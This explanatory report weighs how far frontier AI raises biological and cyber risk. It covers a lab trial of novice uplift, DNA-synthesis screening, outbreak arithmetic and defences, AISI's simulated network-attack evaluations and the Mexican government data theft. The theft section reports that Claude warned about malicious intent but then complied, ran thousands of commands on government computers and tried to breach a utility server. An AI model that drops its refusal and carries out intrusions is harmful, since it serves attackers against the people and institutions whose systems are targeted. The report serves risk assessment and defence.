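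The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Participants also did a warm-up exercise and a measurement task. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group had produced them. Active Site, the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

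| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (additional) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose the share of people who completed all three core tasks as the main result. Four people did so with AI and five without it. None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either, although the difference in growing cells came close. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, significantly more than the 63% without it. Across the whole AI group, people also succeeded at this task about six days sooner than those without AI.

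AI users tended to get further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the group without AI. This could help a real attacker, because someone who gets most of the way in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. But some participants may have got stuck at a late step that neither AI nor more time would have helped them complete.

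Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think the models had helped them less, while people in the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so one or two people could have changed the main result. If two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% compared with 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculated that people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks as people without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

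The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The result does rule out that mid-2025 AI could guide most beginners through the work. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed it, which by a standard calculation implies a true rate between 1% and 13%. Subject experts and forecasters with strong records had expected 27%. Their forecast for the internet group, 12%, was also too high, so they had underestimated the difficulty of the work as well as overestimated the AI.

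To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. At that ratio, if 20% of beginners could do a task without AI, 28% could do it with AI. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than one they had chosen in advance.

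The model's direct estimate was that people using AI were 1.32 times as likely to succeed at the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If three independent steps each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The direct estimate was lower partly because AI users did slightly worse at assembling DNA.

The figures also show that the tasks were not independent. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three tasks. The real rates were higher because people who were good at one task tended to be good at the others. Olvera's multiplication may therefore overstate how hard the work is for the most able beginners,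 who are also the most likely to succeed in an attack.

Righetti was also a senior author of the trial, and he published his estimates of the risk of an epidemic before its results came out. He estimated that a hypothetical AI able to teach laboratory skills would multiply the number of people able to engineer a suitable virus by eleven. The top of the trial's range, 2.62, is far below that, so the models of mid-2025 were probably not the AI he had in mind. In his post for METR, he writes that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the trial's results.

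Laboratory skill is only part of what an attacker needs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed at laboratory work. They thought that, given such a result, the chance of people causing an outbreak would only double.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in several ways. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, they did not have to hide, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The virus was also simpler to make than influenza, according to Active Site. But a real attacker could work for years, study at home and recruit someone with experience, while the participants had 156 hours and could not study outside the building. Because of these differences, the trial is a better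 guide to how AI affects laboratory skill than to anyone's chance of making a weapon.

### Whether the problem was clumsy hands or bad advice

If the beginners failed because the AI misled them, their chances should improve as models make fewer mistakes, but a better chatbot might not have helped them much if they failed mainly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed participants' conversations with the AI in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and they concluded that missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues had already noticed this in the DNA task, where models frequently recommended the wrong designs and materials. AI users ordered their first materials sooner than the other group but were no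 more likely to order the right ones.

The results for growing cells support this explanation. Hong and colleagues expected the task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants succeeded even without AI. Assembling DNA depended more on choosing correctly from written information, and fewer than one in five succeeded. Lack of manual skill can't fully explain this difference, although the tasks also differed in length and in how strictly the judges marked them.

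This makes the trial's result less reassuring about later models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the accuracy of advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. In their example, an older model chose the wrong materials and method, while a newer one chose correctly. Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong answers. Correct advice removes one known reason for failure, though it doesn't guarantee that an experiment will work.

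Beginners might also learn to use the models more effectively. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment could help an AI explain the failure. The evidence that pictures help is weak so far, since people who uploaded more of them did no better at growing cells.

The trial can't show how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds attackers back, because the researchers supplied the materials. Most companies that make DNA to order also screen orders, and a better chatbot does not remove that barrier.

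### Experts may benefit more than beginners

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that someone who needs an AI's help won't know when its advice is bad. Experts can reject a foolish suggestion and still use a good one, and they already have the practical skill. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, thinks people with advanced biology degrees may gain more from AI than people with no scientific background.

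Anthropic's own tests only partly support this. According to Hindustan Times, biologists with doctorates worked much faster with the company's Mythos and Opus models, and wrote better plans for complicated virology experiments than biologists who had only the internet. But every plan contained an error that would make the experiment fail. In another test, experts used Mythos to plan a catastrophic attack, and the evaluators found flaws in even the best plans. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas.

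These tests judged plans on paper, and an expert who tried one in a laboratory might notice and fix the error. A large trial of experts doing laboratory work would be more conclusive, but Righetti writes that it would be substantially harder to run than the trial of beginners. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer supervision.

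There are far fewer experts than beginners, and if Amodei is right, experts are less inclined to kill. But they start much closer to success, so a small improvement from AI could matter more to an expert than a large improvement would to a beginner.

Experts can also use biological design tools, AI programs that predict or design proteins and genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers used such tools to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. These programs have been hard for people outside the field to use. A Transformer journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein she half remembered in a well-known database and was soon confused by the results.

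Chatbots may change this by operating the specialist tools for their users. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, could manage the first interactions with such tools. This could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Designing something that works is much harder than getting a program to run, and Lee and colleagues recommend testing agents' design abilities separately. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

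### What developers report about their own models

AI companies have described the danger in stronger terms than the trial suggests. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk, its label for models that could give a novice meaningful help. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards in 2025, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training.

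Amodei went further in his 2026 essay, writing that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial tested models from the same period, including Anthropic's. Its results for beginners doing laboratory work are compatible with a doubling, but a tripling is just outside the range. The trial's results and Anthropic's measurements may not conflict, since Anthropic has tested people's knowledge and written plans, and AI helps more with those than with laboratory work.

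Outsiders have only partly checked these claims. According to Hindustan Times, AISI reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write laboratory plans for making viruses and bacteria. This supports the companies' claims about what models know, but nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed that success became two or three times as likely. OpenAI's rating is a decision about how much caution to apply, so an outside laboratory can't prove it right or wrong.

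Anthropic's report that people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons is even harder to check, because only the company can see the full conversations. The report is evidence that some people ask for such help, but it doesn't show that any of them could have made a weapon, or that they would have got further with Claude than with a search engine.

The companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate the danger. A warning can make a model look powerful and support rules that burden competitors, while a finding of serious danger can delay a product. The laboratory trial is more independent than the companies' own tests, but one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main test before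 they began.

Britain has since created an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to make sure AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. It will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The money could pay for much better evidence, since the Active Site trial cost only $1.9 million. But if the companies give the full amount, two-thirds of the lab's funding will come from developers whose models it may have to criticise.

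As of October 2026, the only large randomised laboratory trial with published results had used mid-2025 models. Active Site planned to publish the results of a follow-up later that year. No such trial can test the whole danger, because building parts of a real weapon to see whether AI helps would probably violate the international treaty that bans biological weapons. Researchers therefore have to use harmless substitutes and estimate how much harder it would be to make a real weapon.

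Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker written tests for each new model in between. A company could then release a model, learn from the next trial that it was more dangerous than expected, and tighten its safeguards. He acknowledges that this works only if the company can still restrict the model after releasing it, so for an open-weight model the trial would have to come before the release.

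## Defending against engineered pandemics

Tests like Righetti's could help keep dangerous models away from most people, but they can't guarantee that nobody gets access. Even a well-advised attacker has to obtain genetic material, and a disease has to spread from person to person before it becomes a pandemic. Defenders can intervene at both stages. AI speeds up some of their work, such as reading genetic sequences and designing vaccines, but the slowest parts depend on factories, regulators and public cooperation.

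### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order custom DNA from companies that synthesise it. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company that screens its orders compares each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. AI may help someone design a sequence, but the design is harmless until somebody turns it into physical material.

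Many synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily, but in one test, reported by MIT researchers in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled a concerning order. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. This was easy for AI companies to request because synthesis companies would bear most of the cost.

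The American government issued a DNA screening policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes its terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside a laboratory) only from certified suppliers.

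A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, using a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

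The previous framework, from 2024, also made screening a condition of federal research money, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But it relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, whereas NIST will now test them and their screeners. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls this real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. He is less sure that NIST will get the money to do so much work in so little time.

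The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. This is a serious gap because a lone attacker is unlikely to have federal funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers, but a company that sells only to private buyers can save money by not screening. Esvelt also sees a weakness in the 50-nucleotide minimum. According to 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy covers only new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it.

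NTI wants Congress to combine two existing bills into a law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is. The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A law would also last longer than an executive policy, which a later president can revise.

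Even a complete American law would not cover foreign suppliers, and about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could still spread abroad because foreign companies will want to keep selling to American customers. She also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. This commercial pressure should work on large exporters, but it won't affect a small company with no American customers.

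Screeners also need constant updates. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned proteins evaded screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study was published. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists of known threats won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms. It describes that ability as well beyond today's best AI, though perhaps closer than it seems. AI may also help screeners by predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does instead of looking it up in a list.

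*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In the MIT test, only 5% of suppliers turned the order down. If the second target is met, an attacker who picks a provider at random will have a 90% chance that the provider recognises the order as dangerous. Reporting the order to the police could then matter more than refusing it, because a report might stop the attacker from trying another provider.

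### What a few weeks cost

If an attacker gets past these checks and releases a contagious disease, the damage depends heavily on how quickly people respond. Suppose 100 people are infected on the first day and the number doubles every five days. After t days the number of infections is

100 × 2^(t/5)

If an outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every five days, it reaches 6,400 infections after 30 days and about 105 million after 100 days. Actual growth would slow as people became immune or began to avoid each other. But a five-day delay early on still doubles the number of infections a response has to deal with.

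The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If R is 3 and cases double every five days, each round of infection takes about eight days. A measure that cuts transmission by 70% lowers R from 3 to 0.9, so each round is a tenth smaller than the last.

The table shows what happens if such a measure is already in place on the first day.

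| Cut in transmission | R | Infections on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 105 million |
| 40% | 1.8 | 166,000 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 17,000 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 26 |

Halving transmission would cut the number of infections on day 100 of this outbreak from about 105 million to about 17,000. The outbreak would continue, but a health service that could not cope with 105 million patients could treat 17,000 while it waited for a vaccine.

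The same measures do less good if they start late. With an R of 0.9, each current infection leads to about nine more before the outbreak dies out. If the 70% cut begins on the first day, the 100 original infections lead to about 900 more. If it begins on day 30, another 57,600 infections follow, and if it begins on day 60, another 3.7 million follow.

### Noticing the outbreak

Doctors could easily mistake the first cases of an engineered disease for flu, so health agencies also look for outbreaks that no doctor has reported. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for American biosecurity that includes this kind of monitoring. A summary by its publisher, Harvard's Belfer Center, emphasises wastewater surveillance, genomic monitoring and a network of laboratories with steady funding. Wastewater surveillance means testing sewage for traces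 of disease, which can reveal infections in people who never see a doctor. In genomic monitoring, laboratories read the genetic material in samples and look for anything unusual.

AI can sort through this material much faster than people can. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. That could be useful in a remote clinic, though the capability is so far only the company's claim.

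Faster analysis can detect a disease only if someone has taken samples from infected people. Suppose a health agency tests one in every thousand infected people. In the example above, it has a 9.5% chance of finding a case among the first 100 infections, 55% among the 800 infections on day 15, and 99.8% among the 6,400 on day 30. If it tests only one in ten thousand, the chance on day 30 falls to 47%, and the agency has to wait about 17 days longer, until there are ten times as many infections, for the same chance of finding a case.

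False alarms limit how quickly officials can act. If 1,000 monitoring sites each send one sample a day, and the test wrongly flags one sample in a thousand, there will be about one false alarm a day. No government would close schools because of a single positive result, so laboratories need a second test to confirm it, and an official with the authority to act has to believe it. AI might shorten confirmation from days to hours, but if infections double every five days, a minister who waits ten days for more certainty will face four times as many.

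### Masks and cleaner air

Masks and air filters can protect people before anyone has identified the disease. They work against any germ that travels through the air, so defenders don't need to guess what an attacker will choose. They do little against diseases that spread in other ways.

The filter in an N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask, must stop at least 95% of test particles. Wearers usually get less protection than that because air leaks around the edges and they take their masks off to eat. Cleaner air protects everyone in a room, even if they do nothing. If ventilation removes germs as fast as two complete changes of air an hour would, and filters add the equivalent of four more, the average concentration of germs in a well-mixed room falls by two-thirds. People sitting next to an infected person benefit less because they breathe in germs before the filters can remove them.

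Masks and air filters might together achieve the 70% cut. Suppose 60% of transmission happens in shared indoor air, and filters prevent two-thirds of that. Transmission then falls by 40%. If masks prevent half of what remains, 30% of the original transmission is left, and R falls from 3 to 0.9. But if half as many people wear masks, and masks therefore prevent only a quarter of what remains, R is 1.35 and the outbreak grows. These percentages are invented. An outbreak with an R of 6 would keep growing even after a 70% cut.

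AI adds little to these defences. It could help an engineer find badly ventilated rooms or plan deliveries, but people still have to manufacture the masks and install the filters. In 2020, hospitals in rich countries ran so short of disposable masks that staff reused them, because stockpiles were small and factories could not expand production quickly enough. Governments can avoid a repeat by buying reusable respirators in advance. If each one cost $30, equipping 50 million workers in hospitals, food supply, power and water would cost $1.5 billion, not counting storage, training or replacement filters. For comparison, decontaminating postal buildings after the 2001 anthrax letters, which infected 22 people, cost over $200 million, according to the Hindustan Times.

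Air cleaning takes longer because it involves millions of separate buildings, many of whose owners see no profit in it. But it would also reduce ordinary colds and flu, so a government could justify the cost even if no attack ever came, which is harder to do for a stockpile of respirators.

### Vaccines and treatments

A vaccine can end an outbreak that masks and filters have only slowed. Designing the vaccine is already the quickest part of developing it. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. No Western government authorised a fully tested Covid vaccine until that December. Laboratory studies, manufacturing and trials in people took up most of those nearly eleven months, so an AI that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days.

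AI could save more time by picking candidates that are less likely to fail, or by improving production. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins. The ingredient cost of a standard test protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram. That is a useful saving, but the laboratory still needed human staff, and making billions of vaccine doses would require much more than cheaper ingredients.

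Treatments may benefit more from AI. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Claude designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important early step in making a drug. Anthropic has not made its most capable model's protein design abilities generally available, because they could also help someone develop a weapon. Drug researchers would need those abilities urgently if a new disease appeared, so it would help to vet the researchers for access beforehand.

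The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine funder, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be a large improvement, but in the example the outbreak would reach 105 million infections by day 100 if nothing slowed it. Regulators can help by agreeing beforehand what evidence they'll accept, and governments can pay to keep factories ready between outbreaks. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call this readiness a "warm start", according to the Belfer Center.

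The outcome also depends on how many people accept the vaccine. Suppose it stops vaccinated people from catching or passing on the disease 90% of the time. If 80% of people take it, transmission falls by 72% and R drops from 3 to 0.84. If only 70% take it, R is about 1.1 and the outbreak keeps growing slowly. Persuading another tenth of the population to take the vaccine could therefore help as much as improving it.

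### Finding out who did it

Attribution means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. This can take years. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. The Hindustan Times recounts that investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line downwind of a military plant. Later work linked the deaths to an accidental release from a weapons programme.

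Finding an individual can be just as slow. The FBI took almost seven years to conclude that Ivins had sent the 2001 letters, and he died before prosecutors could charge him. The US National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the material came from.

AI can compare a pathogen's genome with thousands of others and look for signs that somebody has altered it. But the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, warns that AI could also help design pathogens that escape existing methods of attribution, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The commission's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI for attribution, surveillance and new medicines. Even with better software, investigators will still need samples and patient records, which a government with something to hide can refuse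 to hand over, as the Soviet Union did.

Attribution may not deter someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, but it would still help the police catch such a person before a second attack. It could also stop a government from blaming a rival state for an individual's attack. American DNA suppliers must now keep records for eight years, which may help investigators trace a sequence to the customer who ordered it.

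### RAND's nine measures

RAND published a strategy in August 2026 that combines most of these defences. The announcement (RAND, 2026) says that no single safeguard can prevent an attack, so the strategy recommends nine that work together. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example through safeguards for open models and managed access to the most sensitive systems. One expands screening of biological materials and their buyers. Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks. The last two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs among companies and governments.

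RAND's strategy varies by attacker. Restricting materials and information may stop a lone individual with little money or training, but a well-funded group or a state can often work around such restrictions. For those attackers, RAND emphasizes raising the cost of an attack and the chance of getting caught. Such restrictions suit the danger from widely available AI because the new attackers Amodei worries about are mostly people without money, training or accomplices.

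RAND also found that several of the nine measures lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone. The table combines RAND's advice on lone individuals with inferences about how each group of measures would work in a single country.

| Measures | Against a lone individual | If one country acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting information and AI tools (3) | Strong, unless he can find an open-weight model with the same ability | Weak, because he can download foreign models |
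| Screening materials and customers (1) | Strong, if every supplier he can reach takes part | Weaker, because he can order from abroad |
| Early warning, attribution and rapid response (3) | Limits the damage, but may not deter him | Still useful at home, though warnings from abroad come late |
| Monitoring AI use and sharing warnings (2) | Useful if he uses a monitored service | Weaker, because he can use a foreign service |

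The measures that could stop a lone individual earliest therefore depend most on cooperation from other countries. A government that doubts it will get that cooperation has more reason to spend on outbreak response, which it can organise by itself.

Monitoring can catch an attacker whose separate actions all look innocent. A DNA order from one company, an equipment purchase from another and a series of questions to a third company's chatbot might together point to a weapons project. But somebody has to combine the three companies' private records to see the pattern, and most of the people who match it will be ordinary scientists. If the system examines a million people, ten of whom are dangerous, and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will flag about 1,000 innocent people and at most ten dangerous ones.

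RAND describes public health preparedness as a form of deterrence, since an attacker has less reason to release a disease if it would infect a few hundred people instead of millions. This might deter someone whose goal is mass death, even if prison doesn't frighten him. It is less likely to deter someone who hasn't thought that far ahead or who would be satisfied with a few victims.

Restrictions also hinder science. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Axios that biological data are freely available because biologists use them to make discoveries and save lives. She proposes tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the most easily misused data. Researchers at poor or little-known institutions may find it hardest to qualify. Guerra says that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. If she is right, there is still some time to build the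 defences, although RAND warns that some will take years.

### Whether attackers keep the advantage

In the August 2025 blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND concluded that biology currently favours the attacker. Amodei holds the same view. Epidemic arithmetic supports this view for vaccines, since even one ready in 100 days could arrive after 105 million infections.

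The numbers are much more favourable for passive defences, which work without anyone having to detect the disease first. Clean air would start to slow an outbreak with the first infection. Filters that protect a school from one attacker's disease also protect it from a thousand attackers' diseases at nearly the same cost, whereas in other areas more attackers usually mean more spending on defence.

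However, few public buildings have this protection today, and fitting it everywhere would take a government years. Money for prevention is uncertain even where plans exist. NTI points out, for example, that NIST's new screening duties depend on whether funding is available. None of the nine measures in RAND's announcement is specifically about clean indoor air or stockpiled masks, though a rapid outbreak response could include masks. Gronvall, who thinks DNA screening is necessary but only one tool among many, wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

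Amodei is therefore probably right about the present and the next few years. The attacker's advantage comes partly from biology and partly from the lack of defences that governments have not built but still could. Respirators are the quickest way to start, because a government can buy and store them without waiting for landlords or foreign governments. But they protect only the people who wear them, and somebody has to notice the outbreak before handing them out. Until buildings have cleaner air, holding down R in the first weeks will depend heavily on early detection and public cooperation.

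## Hacking physical infrastructure, and AI that repairs software

Someone who can't make a disease might try to hurt people by attacking the computers that run power lines, water pumps and hospitals. AI can now take over a small simulated company network without human help. Over the winter of 2025–26, hackers used commercial AI to steal a huge collection of Mexican government records. They also tried to get into a water utility's control system but failed. Defenders use AI too, mostly to find flaws in software before attackers do, but people repair the flaws much more slowly than AI finds them. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain open-source software (whose code anyone can read and reuse), and they had repaired 629.

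### From the office network to the pumps

Organisations that run machinery usually have two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles email, bills and records, while operational technology (OT) controls valves, pumps and power lines. A hacker in the IT network can steal data or lock files, which may be enough to shut a business down. To damage equipment or flood a street, the hacker normally has to reach the OT as well.

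He then has to understand what the equipment does, and knowledge of one plant may be of little use at another. According to HeadTopics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも*, the head of the industrial security company Dragos told reporters in November 2026 that infrastructure differed greatly between countries and industries until about 2021. Substations in Washington and Tokyo had different equipment and ways of communicating, so attackers seeking physical destruction had to design each attack separately. His choice of date suggests that plants have since become more alike, which would let attackers reuse more of their work.

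Many plants also have safety systems that work separately from the ordinary controls and shut down a process when the pressure or temperature gets too high. Some of these are purely mechanical, so a hacker can't switch them off over a network.

Finally, staff can often run the plant by hand. In *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, Hammer describes an attack on a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023. After hackers took over a controller, the operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. Two months later, attackers made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. Hammer, whose newsletter draws on official documents, writes that no cyberattack has blacked out the American grid or delivered contaminated water to an American tap.

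The harm stayed small mostly because of the physical side of the plants and the people working there, and good computer security had little to do with it. The hackers got in easily. The Aliquippa controller still had its factory password, and American agencies counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make, 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. The agencies blamed a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

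### The Ukrainian blackout of 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three power companies in western Ukraine. The United States later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. The hackers had spent months inside the companies' networks. They switched off substations remotely and disabled some of the equipment that operators would have used to switch them back on. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. The companies worked without some of their automation for months afterwards.

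A state agency with trained staff and months of preparation cut power for a few hours. The outage was potentially dangerous in midwinter, but far from the mass deaths that Bostrom and Amodei have in mind.

The harm was limited partly because the substations still had manual switches. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that removing manual controls as systems come to rely on AI could make those systems less resilient during an attack. A company that dismisses its field crews to save money would face the same problem.

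Manual repair also works less well when many places fail at once. If a region's crews could restore five substations an hour, they would need six hours to restore 30, but two and a half days to restore 300. An AI that let one person attack many plants at the same time could therefore do more harm than one that made a single attack more sophisticated. Physical damage would take even longer to repair, because large transformers are made to order and can take more than a year to replace.

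### What AI can do in a simulated network

The simulated company network that AISI used to measure the open-weight lag has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

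With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could easily be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would still produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. But even a 30% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At that rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

A real attacker may not get five attempts, because a company that noticed the first failure could lock the attacker out. AISI's network had no staff watching for intruders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, and that nobody can yet tell how it would perform against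 a well-defended one.

AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the IT part, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so AI can now get from an undefended office network to a simulated industrial system without help.

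AISI also tracks how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether these results mark a lasting acceleration. Both models succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so these tasks can no longer measure further improvement.

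### The theft of Mexican government records

Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that hackers used commercial AI, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) reports that 150 gigabytes of data were stolen, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that figure must include companies, old records or duplicates.

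Both accounts rely on Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up that investigated the theft. The Star describes a single unknown hacker and Live Science a small group, so the case is evidence of what a few people can do with AI, but not necessarily of what one person can do. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a report that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied, and ran thousands of commands on government computers. Anthropic banned the accounts after Gambit had published its claims or told the company about them, when the records had already been stolen.

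The hackers also broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analyses more than 350 files from that intrusion, most of them malicious programs that AI had written. The attackers had shown no interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them. While exploring the network, Claude identified a server connected to the utility's control systems and labelled it a valuable target. It tried to get past the server's login page but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the control systems.

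Dragos concluded that the AI made the attackers faster but gave them no new methods. In hours, it wrote and improved tools that would normally take days or weeks, and it supplied industrial knowledge that the attackers lacked. This is the effect Amodei worries about. But we don't know how much the AI helped, because nobody can rerun the attack with the same people using only a search engine. The attackers got in through the utility's weak office security, and a single login page stopped them.

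### Plans for attacking industrial systems

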